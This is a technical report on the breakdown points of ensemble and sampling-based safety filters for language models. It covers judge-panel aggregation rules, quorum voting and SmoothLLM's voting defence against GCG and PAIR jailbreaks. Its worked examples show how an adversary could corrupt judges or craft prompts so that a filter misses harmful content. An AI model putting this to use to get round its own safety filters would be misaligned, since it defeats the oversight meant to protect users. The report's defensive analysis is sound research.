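# Breakdown points of ensemble and sampling-based safety filters: how many corrupted judges or samples a combined decision can tolerate

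## The breakdown point and the main ways of combining scores

A safety filter for a language model is a program that reads a user's prompt or the model's response and decides whether to let the text through. Many filters combine several outputs. Some average the scores of a panel of judge models, which are language models instructed to grade text. Others run one model on many altered copies of the same prompt and take a vote. Combining outputs helps when single outputs are noisy, but enough wrong outputs can still make the combined result worthless. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1960s. Their standard measure of how much corruption an estimate can tolerate is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad values that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from its uncorrupted value.

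Suppose five judge models score one response for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 10, and their scores are 2, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The filter flags a response when the combined score is at or above a threshold τ, here 5. The judges form a panel of n members, of which m are corrupted. A corrupted member is one whose output may be anything, because of malfunction, bias or an adversary. The filter receives only the scores, so it can't determine whether the judge that returned 2 is corrupted or is the only sound one.

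The function that turns the members' outputs into one result is the aggregation rule. The common rules treat the five scores as follows:

- The mean is the sum divided by n: (2 + 6 + 7 + 9 + 10) / 5 = 6.8.
- A majority vote compares each score with τ and follows the larger side. Four of the five scores reach 5, so the filter flags the response.
- The median is the middle score in sorted order, here 7. With an even number of members it is the average of the two middle scores.
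- The trimmed mean drops the t lowest and t highest scores and averages the rest. With t = 1 it is (6 + 7 + 9) / 3, about 7.3.
- The minimum is 2 and the maximum is 10. A filter that uses the maximum flags a response as soon as one member does, and a filter that uses the minimum flags it only when all members do.

Now suppose that the judge behind the 10 is corrupted and returns −1000. The mean drops to −195.2. The median moves from 7 to 6, and the trimmed mean from 7.3 to 5. (A real judge on a scale from 0 to 10 cannot return −1000. The classical theory assumes that it can, and the consequences of dropping that assumption come up below.)

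### From contaminated data to the breakdown point

The theory grew out of work on ordinary measurement errors. Hampel's (1973) survey of the young field, *Robust Estimation*, cites estimates of about 10 percent "wild shots" in engineering data and 8 to 12 percent gross errors in a spot check of medical records at a clinic. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10 percent wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception".

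Peter Huber had given such errors a mathematical form in 1964. In Huber's contamination model, each observation comes from the distribution

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the normal distribution that the statistician has in mind, H is some unknown distribution, and ε is a small probability. An observation is sound with probability 1 − ε and may be anything otherwise. Huber then looked for the estimator whose variance is smallest in the worst case over all symmetric H. The answer lies between the mean and the median: it treats observations near the centre as the mean does, and it caps the pull of distant ones.

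Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, and published a definition for a sequence of estimators in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). Hampel had worked out how an estimate responds to a tiny amount of contamination, and wanted to know how far one could extrapolate from that. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalls choosing the simplest available marker, the distance at which the estimate goes to infinity, and credits a 1967 paper by Joseph Hodges on the "tolerance of extreme values" as an inspiration. Hampel also gives a rule of thumb that the extrapolation is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point, and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

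Hampel's definition is asymptotic, which means it describes a sample that grows without limit. David Donoho and Huber published a finite-sample version in 1983. Hampel wrote in 2005 that he had never felt the need for a general finite-sample definition. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, replied in effect that the asymptotic form may have misled people, because the breakdown point is most useful in small samples. He argued that with a large, heavily contaminated sample, a statistician often has enough data to study the contamination itself. Panels of judge models are small, often with fewer than ten members, so the finite-sample version is the right one here.

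### Values for a finite panel

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, give the finite-sample definition in the following form. Start from the uncorrupted scores x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and an aggregation rule T. Let an opponent replace at most m of the scores with any numbers whatever, and call the result x′. The breakdown point is

(1/n) · min { m : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞ },

where the supremum (the least upper bound) runs over everything the opponent could do with m replacements. In words, it is the smallest share of members whose replacement removes every limit on how far the result can move.

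Replacing a single score xᵢ with y changes the mean by (y − xᵢ)/n, which grows without limit as y does. One corrupted member can therefore move the mean by any amount, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which falls as the panel grows.

The trimmed mean drops the t highest and t lowest scores and averages the rest. If at most t members are corrupted, every surviving score lies between the lowest and highest sound scores, and so does the average. To see why, suppose a surviving score were higher than every sound score. Then that score and the t scores dropped from the top would all have to come from corrupted members, which contradicts the assumption that there are at most t. The same argument works at the bottom. If t + 1 corrupted members all return arbitrarily high scores, the rule drops only t of them, and the remaining one can make the average arbitrarily high. The breakdown point is therefore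 (t + 1)/n. In large samples this agrees with Hampel's 1973 survey, where a mean that trims a fraction α from each end has breakdown point α.

The median is the trimmed mean with as much trimming as possible. For odd n, t equals (n − 1)/2 and the breakdown point is (n + 1)/(2n), which is 3/5 for five members and 51/101 for 101 members. For even n, the rule averages the two middle scores, t equals n/2 − 1, and the breakdown point is 1/2.

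The minimum and the maximum have breakdown point 1/n, the same as the mean, but each is fragile in only one direction. A single member can lower the minimum arbitrarily far, while raising it without limit takes all n. The breakdown point depends on whichever direction requires fewer corrupted members. The MIT course notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) prove the general result for the score in position j of the sorted list. In this report's notation, its breakdown point is the smaller of j/n and (n − j + 1)/n, which is largest when j is in the middle of the list.

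Published breakdown points for the same rule can differ by 1/n because some authors count the largest number of corrupted members an estimate survives, while others count the smallest number that ruins it. The MIT notes and the lecture slides *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) use the first convention, under which the mean has breakdown point 0 and the median of five has 2/5.

### Replacing members and adding them

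So far, corrupted members have replaced sound ones. Donoho and Huber also considered adding arbitrary values while keeping all the sound observations, and *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) defines the breakdown point this way. It is the smallest share of added values in the enlarged sample that makes the estimate fail. One added value among N sound ones is enough to break the mean, so *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives the mean's breakdown point as 1/(N + 1), the worst possible value. The median fails only once there are as many added values as sound ones, so its breakdown point is exactly 1/2.

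The two counts can look further apart than they are because they apply to panels of different sizes. An attacker who takes over judges in a panel of five needs three to break the median. An attacker who can only add judges to five sound ones needs to add five, which makes a panel of ten. *Some quantitative relationships between two types of finite sample breakdown point* (Zuo, 2001) establishes formal relations between the two versions, since authors had tended to pick whichever was easier to derive. The replacement version suits a filter with a fixed list of judges, while the addition version suits a system that accepts outputs from outside, where an attacker can add new judges but cannot corrupt existing ones. From here on, "breakdown point" means the replacement version.

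### Random faults and chosen ones

In the contamination model, panel members are corrupted by chance, so the number of corrupted members varies from one response to the next. The breakdown point, by contrast, involves no probabilities. It covers an adversary who sees all the scores, picks which m members to corrupt and then chooses the most damaging values for them. Loh's slides call it "a very rough notion" that has nothing to do with the distribution of the data.

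If each of five members is corrupted independently with probability 0.1, the binomial formula gives the probability that enough members are corrupted at once to break each combining rule.

| Rule, with n = 5 | Corrupted members needed | Breakdown point | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, minimum or maximum | 1 | 1/5 | 41% |
| Trimmed mean, t = 1 | 2 | 2/5 | 8.1% |
| Median | 3 | 3/5 | 0.9% |

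The last column overstates the danger from random faults, because they seldom all point the same way, and two extreme scores on opposite sides largely cancel in a median. When faults are not independent, the danger is greater than the column shows. If a single cause corrupts three judges together one time in ten, the median fails up to 10 percent of the time instead of 0.9 percent, even though its breakdown point is still 3/5.

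The effect of a given contamination rate also depends on panel size. Huber (2009) complained that asymptotic theory hides how differently 1 percent contamination behaves in samples of 10 and 1000. At ε = 0.01, a panel of ten has no corrupted members about 90 percent of the time, while a panel of a thousand almost always has about ten.

### Why one half is the limit

No location-equivariant rule can tolerate a corrupted majority. A rule is location-equivariant if adding c to every member's score also adds c to the combined score. This large class includes the mean, the median, the trimmed mean, the minimum and the maximum.

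Davies and Gather illustrate the limit with six numbers: 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, and the same three with a large amount λ added to each. An opponent could have moved either the last three up by λ or the first three down by λ, leaving the other three sound. The six numbers are the same in both cases, so no rule can give an answer close to the truth in both.

The MIT notes prove this by contradiction. Suppose that replacing half the scores in a sample x moves the result of an equivariant rule T by at most some fixed amount M. Adding 3M to every score in x changes the result to T(x) + 3M, because T is equivariant, and replacing half of the shifted scores again moves the result by at most M. A mixed sample w that takes half its scores from x and the other half from the shifted copy differs from each in only half of its places. T(w) must therefore lie within M of both T(x) and T(x) + 3M, which is impossible.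 For odd n, the same construction works with (n + 1)/2 replacements. No equivariant rule can therefore have a breakdown point above 1/2 for even n or (n + 1)/(2n) for odd n, and the median attains both values.

The argument works only if the opponent copies the sound scores exactly. Davies and Gather point out that if the fourth number were 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, the two groups would no longer have the same spacing, and an equivariant rule could use the difference to pick the right group. Hampel was unimpressed, and guessed in the 2005 discussion that such a rule would have a breakdown point of about 0.005 once the definition also allows for small rounding errors.

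Equivariance is the key assumption. A rule that always returns 5 never breaks down, but it is useless. A more serious exception arises when the range of possible values is known in advance. Davies and Gather note that a rule can then reach a breakdown point of 1 by clipping its result to that range. Judge scores have a fixed range, such as 0 to 10, so the combined score cannot grow without bound, and even the mean never breaks down under the literal definition.

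On a bounded scale, the breakdown point still describes how much control the corrupted members have. One corrupted member in five can shift the mean by at most 10/5 = 2 points. Two can move the median, but only within the range of the sound scores. Three can set the median to any value on the scale by all returning that value, regardless of the sound scores. A 2-point shift may be enough to carry a score across τ, so yes-or-no decisions need a different count, the number of corrupted members that reverses the decision on a particular item.

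### What the median costs when every member is sound

If the median tolerates the most corruption, the obvious question is why anyone would use another rule. The reason is noise. Suppose that all members are sound and that their scores scatter around the right value with independent normal (Gaussian) errors of variance σ². The mean then has variance σ²/n. The median of a large panel has variance of about

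πσ²/(2n) ≈ 1.57 σ²/n,

because it uses the outer scores only to locate the middle and throws away how far out they lie. The ratio of the two variances, 2/π or about 64 percent, is the median's efficiency: a hundred members under the median are about as precise as 64 under the mean. In small panels the loss is milder. For five members the median's variance is about 0.287σ² against 0.2σ² for the mean, so five judges do the work of three and a half.

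The mean loses its advantage over the median with only a little contamination. Hampel's 1973 survey recounts an example of John Tukey's, in which a fraction ε of the observations comes from a normal distribution three times as wide as the rest. These outliers are mild, and many would go unnoticed. At ε = 0.1, the mean's variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 times σ²/n, and the median's is about the same. A mean that trims 6 percent of the observations from each end stays above roughly 95 percent efficiency for contamination anywhere from 0 to 10 percent.

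Tukey's outliers fall evenly on both sides. Corruption that pushes in one direction, as an attacker's would, adds a bias that does not shrink as the panel grows. Huber explains in the 2009 paper that allowing for this bias in the asymptotic theory would automatically have made the median, which he calls "relatively inefficient", the best estimator. He set that result aside because random variation usually matters more at practical sample sizes. A rough calculation supports this for panels. If 10 percent of the scores lie far out on one side, the median shifts by about 0.14σ, and its random error stays larger than that until the panel has around a hundred members. However, this assumes that only 10 percent of the scores are corrupted, and an adversary has no reason to stop at that share.

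Trimming is the usual compromise between the mean and the median. Hampel's survey illustrates it with ten differences in extra sleep under two drugs, from a 1905 experiment. Seven of the differences lie between 0.8 and 1.8, and the other three are 0.0, 2.4 and 4.6. Textbooks had reprinted them for decades as an example of normally distributed data. The mean is 1.58, but it would be 1.24 without the 4.6. The median is 1.30, and the mean after trimming two values from each end is 1.33. The median's 95 percent confidence interval, 0.8 to 2.4, is hardly narrower than the mean's, 0.70 to 2.46. The trimmed mean's interval, 0.87 to 1.79, is about half as wide as the mean's. With ten values, this trimmed mean breaks down when three are corrupted, and the median when five are.

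## How many corrupted judges reverse a yes-or-no decision

An adversary who wants a harmful response to pass only has to push the combined score just below the threshold τ. The number needed to flip is the smallest number of corrupted members that can reverse the filter's decision on a particular item, in either direction.

Statisticians have tried to apply the classical breakdown point to bounded quantities, with mixed results. David Tyler (2005), in a comment on *Breakdown and groups* by Davies and Gather, mentioned an alternative definition in which a rule breaks down when corruption can push its result to the edge of the possible range. Suppose seven judges all score an item above 0. An adversary must corrupt all seven to bring the mean down to 0, six for the trimmed mean with t = 1, five for t = 2, and four for the median. The classical counts for the same rules are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so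 the alternative reverses the ranking. Neither ranking describes a filter well, because τ lies in the middle of the scale.

In another comment on the same paper, Xuming He (2005) advised readers to "remember the spirit, not the letter" of any definition of breakdown, and noted that the term means different things for different tasks. A classifier, for example, could count as broken once it does no better than random guessing.

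In *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Davies and Gather replied that bounded quantities often have no point of collapse. One example uses rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises with another. They start with 20 data points whose rank correlation is −0.332 and move the points one at a time. The correlation is 0.278 after three moves, 0.878 after nine and 1 after fourteen, and each value is reasonable for the data at that stage. By contrast, when they move values in a sample of 20 standard normal values about 200 units to the right, the median stays near 0 for nine moves and jumps to about 100 at the tenth.

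A panel's mean score shifts gradually, as the correlation does, but the decision changes abruptly when the mean crosses the threshold. At τ = 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the decision, just as a drop from 1 to 0 does.

To state the definition exactly, write φ(x) = 1 if the filter flags the scores x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and φ(x) = 0 if it lets the item through. The number needed to flip at x is

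min { m : φ(x′) ≠ φ(x) for some x′ that differs from x in at most m scores },

where all the scores in x′ must lie on the judges' scale. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define the same quantity for statistical tests, divided by n. They also define a separate version for each direction. For a filter, one direction turns a correct flag into a miss, and the other turns a correct pass into a false alarm.

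### The same count in statistical testing

A statistical test is also a yes-or-no rule, because it either rejects a hypothesis, such as "this drug has no effect", or does not. Ylvisaker (1977), in *Test Resistance*, defined a test's resistance to acceptance and to rejection. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2022), in *Fragility Measures for Typical Cases*, describe resistance as the smallest fraction of observations that can determine the decision whatever the other observations are. In 1990 Xuming He and two colleagues extended the breakdown point to tests and calculated how much contamination of a whole population can hide a real effect or produce a spurious one. Zhang (1996), in *The sample breakdown points of tests*, instead asked how many observations in a given data set would have to change to reverse the result.

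The number of corrupted judges needed to flip a decision is Zhang's count applied to a panel's scores. It can be much smaller than Ylvisaker's resistance. In a majority vote of seven judges, any four can always dictate the result, so the resistance is four in both directions. But if only four judges flag an item, corrupting one of them is enough to reverse the decision.

Medical researchers call Zhang's count the fragility index, the number of patients whose outcomes would have to differ for a trial's conclusion to change. Alexander and colleagues give a simulated trial in which 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 controls have some event. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.49). If seven of those 15 controls had not had the event, p would have been 0.03, reversing the conclusion of a trial with 800 participants.

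The number of observations that must be altered to reverse a test's decision depends on how far the data lie from the threshold. Ke and Avella Medina reanalyse a trial of calcium and blood pressure with 21 men, in which the test finds no significant effect. Altering a single measurement can make the effect significant at the 5 percent level, but not at the stricter 0.1 percent level. In their simulations with 500 to 2000 observations, the share that had to be altered to overturn a result grew with the size of the effect.

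Even a classical breakdown point can depend on the data. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) shows this for the median absolute deviation, which measures spread as the median distance from the median. In a sample of 11 values, five of them equal to 1.3, changing one value can reduce the measured spread to zero, which counts as breakdown. With 11 distinct values, it takes five changes. A yes-or-no filter's breakdown point normally depends on the items it judges, so a statement like "this panel tolerates two corrupted judges" is incomplete unless it specifies those items.

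### Seven judges and one harmful response

Suppose seven judges score a harmful response 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.3, and the filter flags at τ = 0.5 or above. None of the judges is corrupted, but the one that returned 0.3 is mistaken. An adversary now wants the filter to miss the response.

The best attack on each rule below is to corrupt the judges with the highest scores and set those scores to 0. This makes every position in the sorted list of scores as low as an adversary with m corrupted judges can make it, and lowering a score never raises the result under any of these rules. The table shows the combined result as the adversary corrupts more judges.

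| Rule | No corrupted judges | One | Two | Three | Number needed to flip | Classical count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.671 | 0.543 | 0.421 | 0.307 | 2 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, t = 1 | 0.700 | 0.590 | 0.430 | 0.290 | 2 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, t = 2 | 0.700 | 0.617 | 0.483 | 0.283 | 2 | 3 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 3 | 4 |
| Majority vote | 6 of 7 flag | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 3 | – |

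(A vote has no classical count of its own, since its output is only yes or no.)

The mean tolerates more corrupted judges than its classical count implies, because a corrupted score cannot fall below 0. The seven scores add up to 4.7, and the filter flags as long as the total is at least 7 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the adversary must remove more than 1.2. Corrupting the top judge removes at most 0.9, which is too little, but corrupting the top two can remove 1.75. In general, the adversary can stop the mean from flagging with the smallest m for which the m highest scores add up to more than n(x̄ − τ), where x̄ is the mean of the original scores. The difference x̄ − τ is the item's margin, here about 0.17.

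For the trimmed mean with t = 1, the two counts agree by coincidence. When two judges return 0, one zero remains after trimming, but it reverses the decision only if the other scores are fairly low. If all seven judges had originally returned 0.9, the adversary would have had to corrupt four.

With t = 2, the filter fails one judge earlier than the classical count suggests. It drops both zeros, along with 0.8 and 0.7, and averages the remaining scores of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.3, all from sound judges. The classical guarantee still holds, since the result lies within the range of the sound scores, but that range, 0.3 to 0.8, includes τ. The median fails in the same way at three corrupted judges, when it returns the mistaken judge's 0.3. If every sound judge had scored at least 0.5, neither rule's decision could have flipped before its classical count.

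The number needed to flip assumes that the adversary chooses which judges to corrupt. Alexander and colleagues object that the fragility index similarly depends on which patients are chosen. In their example, the seven patients had to come from 15 controls who made up about 1.9 percent of the trial. They propose a stochastic version, the smallest group size at which more than a given share (by default, half) of all possible groups could reverse the result.

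The same calculation distinguishes the three means in the table, which all have a number needed to flip of 2. Seven judges form 21 pairs. Setting both judges in a pair to 0 flips the plain mean for 14 pairs, the trimmed mean with t = 1 for 12, and the trimmed mean with t = 2 for 6. No pair flips the median. Of the 35 groups of three, 20 flip the median and all 35 flip the plain mean.

Random faults can thus do much less damage than the worst case allows. *Three-group variance-ratio tests for heteroscedasticity in linear regression* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a test of whether the noise in a data set is uneven. Well-placed outliers in about 8 percent of the data can force the test to reject, while randomly placed outliers in 10 percent of the data raised its false rejection rate only to between 7 and 11 percent. But concentrated outliers distorted the test well before there were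 enough of them to force its decision.

In practice, some of the scores a filter receives may already be corrupted, and the filter can't compare them with the originals. It can still use the number needed to flip, calculated from the received scores. If at most m scores were corrupted, changing at most m of the received scores would restore the originals. So if reversing the decision on the received scores would take more than m changes, the uncorrupted panel must have reached the same decision.

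Suppose the filter receives the seven scores above and its operator assumes that at most two judges are corrupted. If the filter uses the median, the operator can conclude that the uncorrupted panel would also have flagged the response. If the filter uses the mean, the operator can conclude this only by assuming that at most one judge is corrupted. In both cases, the uncorrupted panel's decision can still be wrong.

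### Why the median and the majority vote agree

In the table, the median and the majority vote take the same number of corrupted judges to flip because they always make the same decision when n is odd. The median is the h-th highest score, where h = (n + 1)/2.

- If the median is at least τ, then so are the h − 1 scores ranked above it. At least h judges vote to flag, which is a majority.
- If at least h judges vote to flag, then at least h scores reach τ. The h-th highest score must be one of those that reach it, so the median is at least τ.

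The proof holds for any h from 1 to n, not just a majority. Comparing the h-th highest score with τ gives the same decision as requiring at least h votes. The maximum score corresponds to h = 1 and the minimum to h = n. In *Morphological Filters-Part II*, Maragos and Schafer prove this for filters that remove noise from images and other signals. Engineers say that such filters "commute with thresholding".

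Maragos and Schafer also show that the median can be computed without sorting. Seven judges form 35 possible groups of four, and the median is the highest of the groups' lowest scores. The filter therefore flags an item exactly when all four judges in at least one group flag it. To make the filter miss an item, an adversary must stop at least one judge in every such group from flagging it.

The median still gives more information than the vote. An operator can use it to rank items by severity or to try out a new τ without running the judges again. But it gives no extra protection against corrupted judges at a fixed τ.

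With an even number of judges the equivalence fails, because the median averages the two middle scores. Four judges who return 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 split two to two at τ = 0.5, and their median of 0.55 flags the item. Judges who return 0.6, 0.55, 0.1 and 0 also split two to two, but their median of 0.325 does not flag it. The median breaks a tie in favor of whichever middle score is farther from τ.

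A judge's score of 0.8 rarely has a precise meaning, so a developer could just as well square every score and the threshold. Each judge's vote would stay the same, and so would the median's decision. (Maragos and Schafer state this for any monotonic transformation.) The mean's decision can change, though. With squared scores and a threshold of 0.25, flipping the mean of the seven judges takes three corrupted judges instead of two. The number needed to flip the mean therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

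### Confident and lukewarm scores

Suppose that all n judges are sound and give a harmful item the same score s, and that an adversary sets m of the scores to 0. The mean becomes (n − m)s/n. It falls below τ when

m > n(1 − τ/s).

For seven judges and τ = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Score that every sound judge gives | Number needed to flip the mean | Number needed to flip a majority vote |
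|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 4 |

A mean over confident scores can therefore tolerate as many corrupted judges as a vote, even though its classical breakdown count is 1. The vote ignores how far each score lies above τ, so it tolerates as many corrupted judges when all scores are 0.55 as when all are 1.0. If every judge returns 0.55, the mean has almost no margin, and one corrupted judge can reverse the decision.

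A majority vote with odd n withstands (n − 1)/2 corrupted judges, which leaves (n + 1)/2 sound ones. At τ = 0.5, the mean withstands the same number if (n + 1)s/(2n) is at least 1/2, so the sound judges' score s must be at least n/(n + 1). This minimum is 0.75 for three judges, 0.875 for seven and about 0.99 for 101. Adding judges raises the number that either rule can withstand, but the mean matches the vote only if the sound judges' scores also move closer to 1.

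When τ is low, the mean can tolerate more corrupted judges than the majority vote before it misses a harmful response. At τ = 0.2, the mean of the original seven-judge panel still flags the response after four corruptions (0.207) and fails at the fifth, while the median fails at the fourth. But a low τ also makes the mean more prone to false alarms. If all seven judges would give a benign text 0, corrupting two of them to return 1 raises the mean to 0.286 and triggers a flag, whereas flipping the median takes four corrupted judges.

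This happens because averaging the scores of confident judges, which are all 0 or 1, is equivalent to counting votes. The mean reaches τ when the number of ones is at least nτ, so the required number of votes is nτ rounded up. With seven judges, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces that number from four to two.

### How large a quorum to require

A filter can also set the required number of votes directly, as a quorum h, and flag an item when at least h of its n members vote to flag it. The value of h determines how the filter divides its protection between misses and false alarms.

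Take first a harmful item that all n members would flag. If m corrupted members vote to let it through, n − m votes remain. The filter still flags the item as long as n − m ≥ h, so it tolerates n − h corrupted members before a miss. Now take a benign item that no sound member would flag. Corrupted members can supply m votes to flag it, and the filter lets the item through as long as m < h. It therefore tolerates h − 1 corrupted members before a false alarm. The two tolerances add up to

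(n − h) + (h − 1) = n − 1,

whatever the quorum. For seven judges, this gives:

| Quorum | Corrupted judges tolerated before a miss | Corrupted judges tolerated before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any judge flags (h = 1) | 6 | 0 |
| Two judges (h = 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Majority (h = 4) | 3 | 3 |
| Unanimity (h = 7) | 0 | 6 |

If a flag from any judge blocks an item, one sound judge is enough to stop a harmful item, but one corrupted judge can block every benign one. If all judges must flag an item to block it, one corrupted judge can let everything through. A majority rule treats the two errors alike, which makes sense only if they are about equally harmful or if the operator doesn't know which one an adversary will aim for.

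No aggregation rule can exceed this total. Suppose a rule always flags a harmful item when at most a members are corrupted and the sound members all give it the score s. Suppose it also always lets a benign item through when at most b members are corrupted and the sound members all give it the score r. If a + b were n or more, the n members could be split so that at most a return r and the rest, at most b, return s. These scores could come from the harmful item if the members returning r were corrupted, so the rule would have to flag it. They could also come from the benign item if the members returning s were corrupted, so the rule would have to let it through. The rule can't do both, so a + b is at most n − 1.

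The argument resembles the one that limits the classical breakdown point to about one half, but it does not require equivariance. It applies to any function of the members' scores, including weighted votes and trimmed means. When sound members are unanimous, a quorum vote always reaches the limit of n − 1, but a mean may fall far short. For example, if seven judges give harmful items 0.6 and benign items 0.4, the mean at τ = 0.5 tolerates only one corrupted judge in each direction, a total of two out of a possible six.

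Sound members also make mistakes, and each one lowers the tolerance by one. If u sound members wrongly vote to pass a harmful item, the filter tolerates up to n − h − u corrupted members without missing it. If v sound members wrongly vote to flag a benign item, the filter tolerates up to h − 1 − v corrupted members without a false alarm. In the seven-judge example, the judge that returned 0.3 wrongly voted to pass, so u = 1 and the majority vote tolerates 7 − 4 − 1 = 2 corrupted judges.

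Extreme quorums are especially sensitive to such mistakes. Suppose each of seven sound judges independently flags 5 percent of benign items by mistake. If one flag is enough to block an item, the filter wrongly blocks 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent, of benign items, even with no adversary. A majority vote wrongly blocks about 0.02 percent. If blocking requires all seven flags and each judge independently misses 5 percent of harmful items, the filter misses about 30 percent of them.

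## Voting over randomly altered copies of a prompt: SmoothLLM and its successors

Filters that run one model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt use a technique called smoothing, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. The N copies are the members of the ensemble, and a copy of a harmful prompt counts as corrupted if the model complies with it instead of refusing.

For language models, smoothing began as a defence against one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse). In this type, an automated search finds a suffix, a string of apparently meaningless characters that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The best-known such search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) reported in *SmoothLLM* that changing a small share of a suffix's characters usually makes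 the model refuse again.

### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM handles each prompt in five steps:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters a share q of the characters in each. It can swap characters for random ones, insert extra ones or overwrite a continuous patch. The filter doesn't know whether a prompt contains a suffix, so it alters the whole text.
2. The model responds to every copy.
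3. A judge labels each response 1 if the model complied and 0 if it didn't. The judge can be another language model or a simple search for phrases such as "I'm sorry".
4. The filter compares the share of 1s with a margin γ, normally 1/2. The vote goes to compliance only if the share exceeds γ.
5. The filter picks a random response that agrees with the vote and returns it.

A tie therefore counts as a refusal, so with ten copies, an attack succeeds only if the model complies with at least six.

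The first tests used Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models from 2023. GCG suffixes succeeded on 98 percent of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51 percent of those to Llama 2. With random swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut both rates below 1 percent. With two copies and 10 percent of characters swapped, it cut the rate to 13.9 percent for Vicuna and 3.1 percent for Llama 2.

The defence did less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request as persuasive, fluent text. PAIR's success rate fell from 82 to 47 percent on Vicuna, from 50 to 25 percent on GPT-4 and from 76 to 12 percent on GPT-3.5. The GCG result is also less impressive than it looks, because Robey and colleagues found that a simple filter that rejects improbable text stops GCG about equally well.

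Altering the text also makes answers to ordinary questions less accurate. With 20 copies and patches covering 5 percent of each prompt, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and from 33.8 to 25.6 percent on OpenBookQA, a science test.

With four copies or fewer, altering 20 percent of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured attack success rate than altering less. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the judge counted that reply as a jailbreak. All the copies depend on the same judge, so adding copies doesn't remove its mistakes.

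### When voting helps and when it hurts

Let p be the chance that the model refuses one altered copy of a particular harmful prompt. The filter alters each copy independently, so the number of refusals among N copies follows a binomial distribution. The filter blocks the prompt if at least half the copies produce refusals, which happens with probability

Σ C(N, t) · pᵗ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

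Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose which t copies the model refuses, and the other factors give the probability of each such choice. For odd N, where ties can't occur, the results look like this:

| Chance p of refusing one copy | Blocked with 3 copies | With 11 copies | With 101 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 7.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 25% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
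| 0.6 | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 92% | over 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

Above one half, more copies help the defender. Below one half, they help the attacker, because the vote then settles more and more reliably on compliance. If the model refuses a single copy 40 percent of the time, a filter with 101 copies blocks the prompt only 2 percent of the time. For even N, the tie rule moves the turning point slightly in the defender's favor, to about 0.42 for ten copies. (The one-half limit on the breakdown point is a separate result, about how many members an adversary controls.)

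How far above one half does p have to be? Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, answer this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. The chance that the share of refusals falls short of p by s or more is at most e^(−2Ns²). The vote fails only if the share falls below 1/2, so s = p − 1/2. The failure probability is then at most ε whenever

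p ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ε = 0.05, this gives 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with a hundred. The second term accounts for sampling error and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Lin and colleagues describe it as required. By the exact binomial formula, a p of about 0.70 is enough for 95 percent success with ten copies, and about 0.58 is enough with a hundred.

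In practice, the filter doesn't know p for an incoming prompt and can only estimate it from the votes. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, calculate what a unanimous vote can establish. If all N copies agree, the lower end of the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the chance that a copy votes that way is 0.025^(1/N). This is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six, so a filter with fewer than six copies can never show at this level that p exceeds one half. (A one-sided test at 5 percent needs five copies.)

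### What the attacker can influence

SmoothLLM draws its random alterations after the prompt arrives, so an attacker can't choose six of the ten copies and set their outputs directly, as an attacker who controls judges on a panel can. Given the prompt, the copies are independent of one another.

An attacker can write a prompt that lowers p, the probability that a copy is refused, for all the copies at once. At p = 0.9, six or more of ten copies comply about 0.015 percent of the time. At p = 0.3, they do so 85 percent of the time. The number of copies needed to flip a unanimous refusal is six in both cases, so it is a poor measure of how safe the filter is. Huber's contamination model is a closer fit, except that the attacker can influence the contamination rate.

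The value of p also varies between prompts, so an average over many prompts can be misleading. An example comes from Robey and colleagues, who tested both an ordinary majority and a margin of (N − 1)/N, under which the vote goes to compliance only if every copy complies. If p were the same for all PAIR prompts, the 47 percent attack rate on Vicuna with ten copies and an ordinary majority would put p at about 0.46, and all ten copies would comply only 0.2 percent of the time. But the measured attack rate under the stricter margin was 43 percent.

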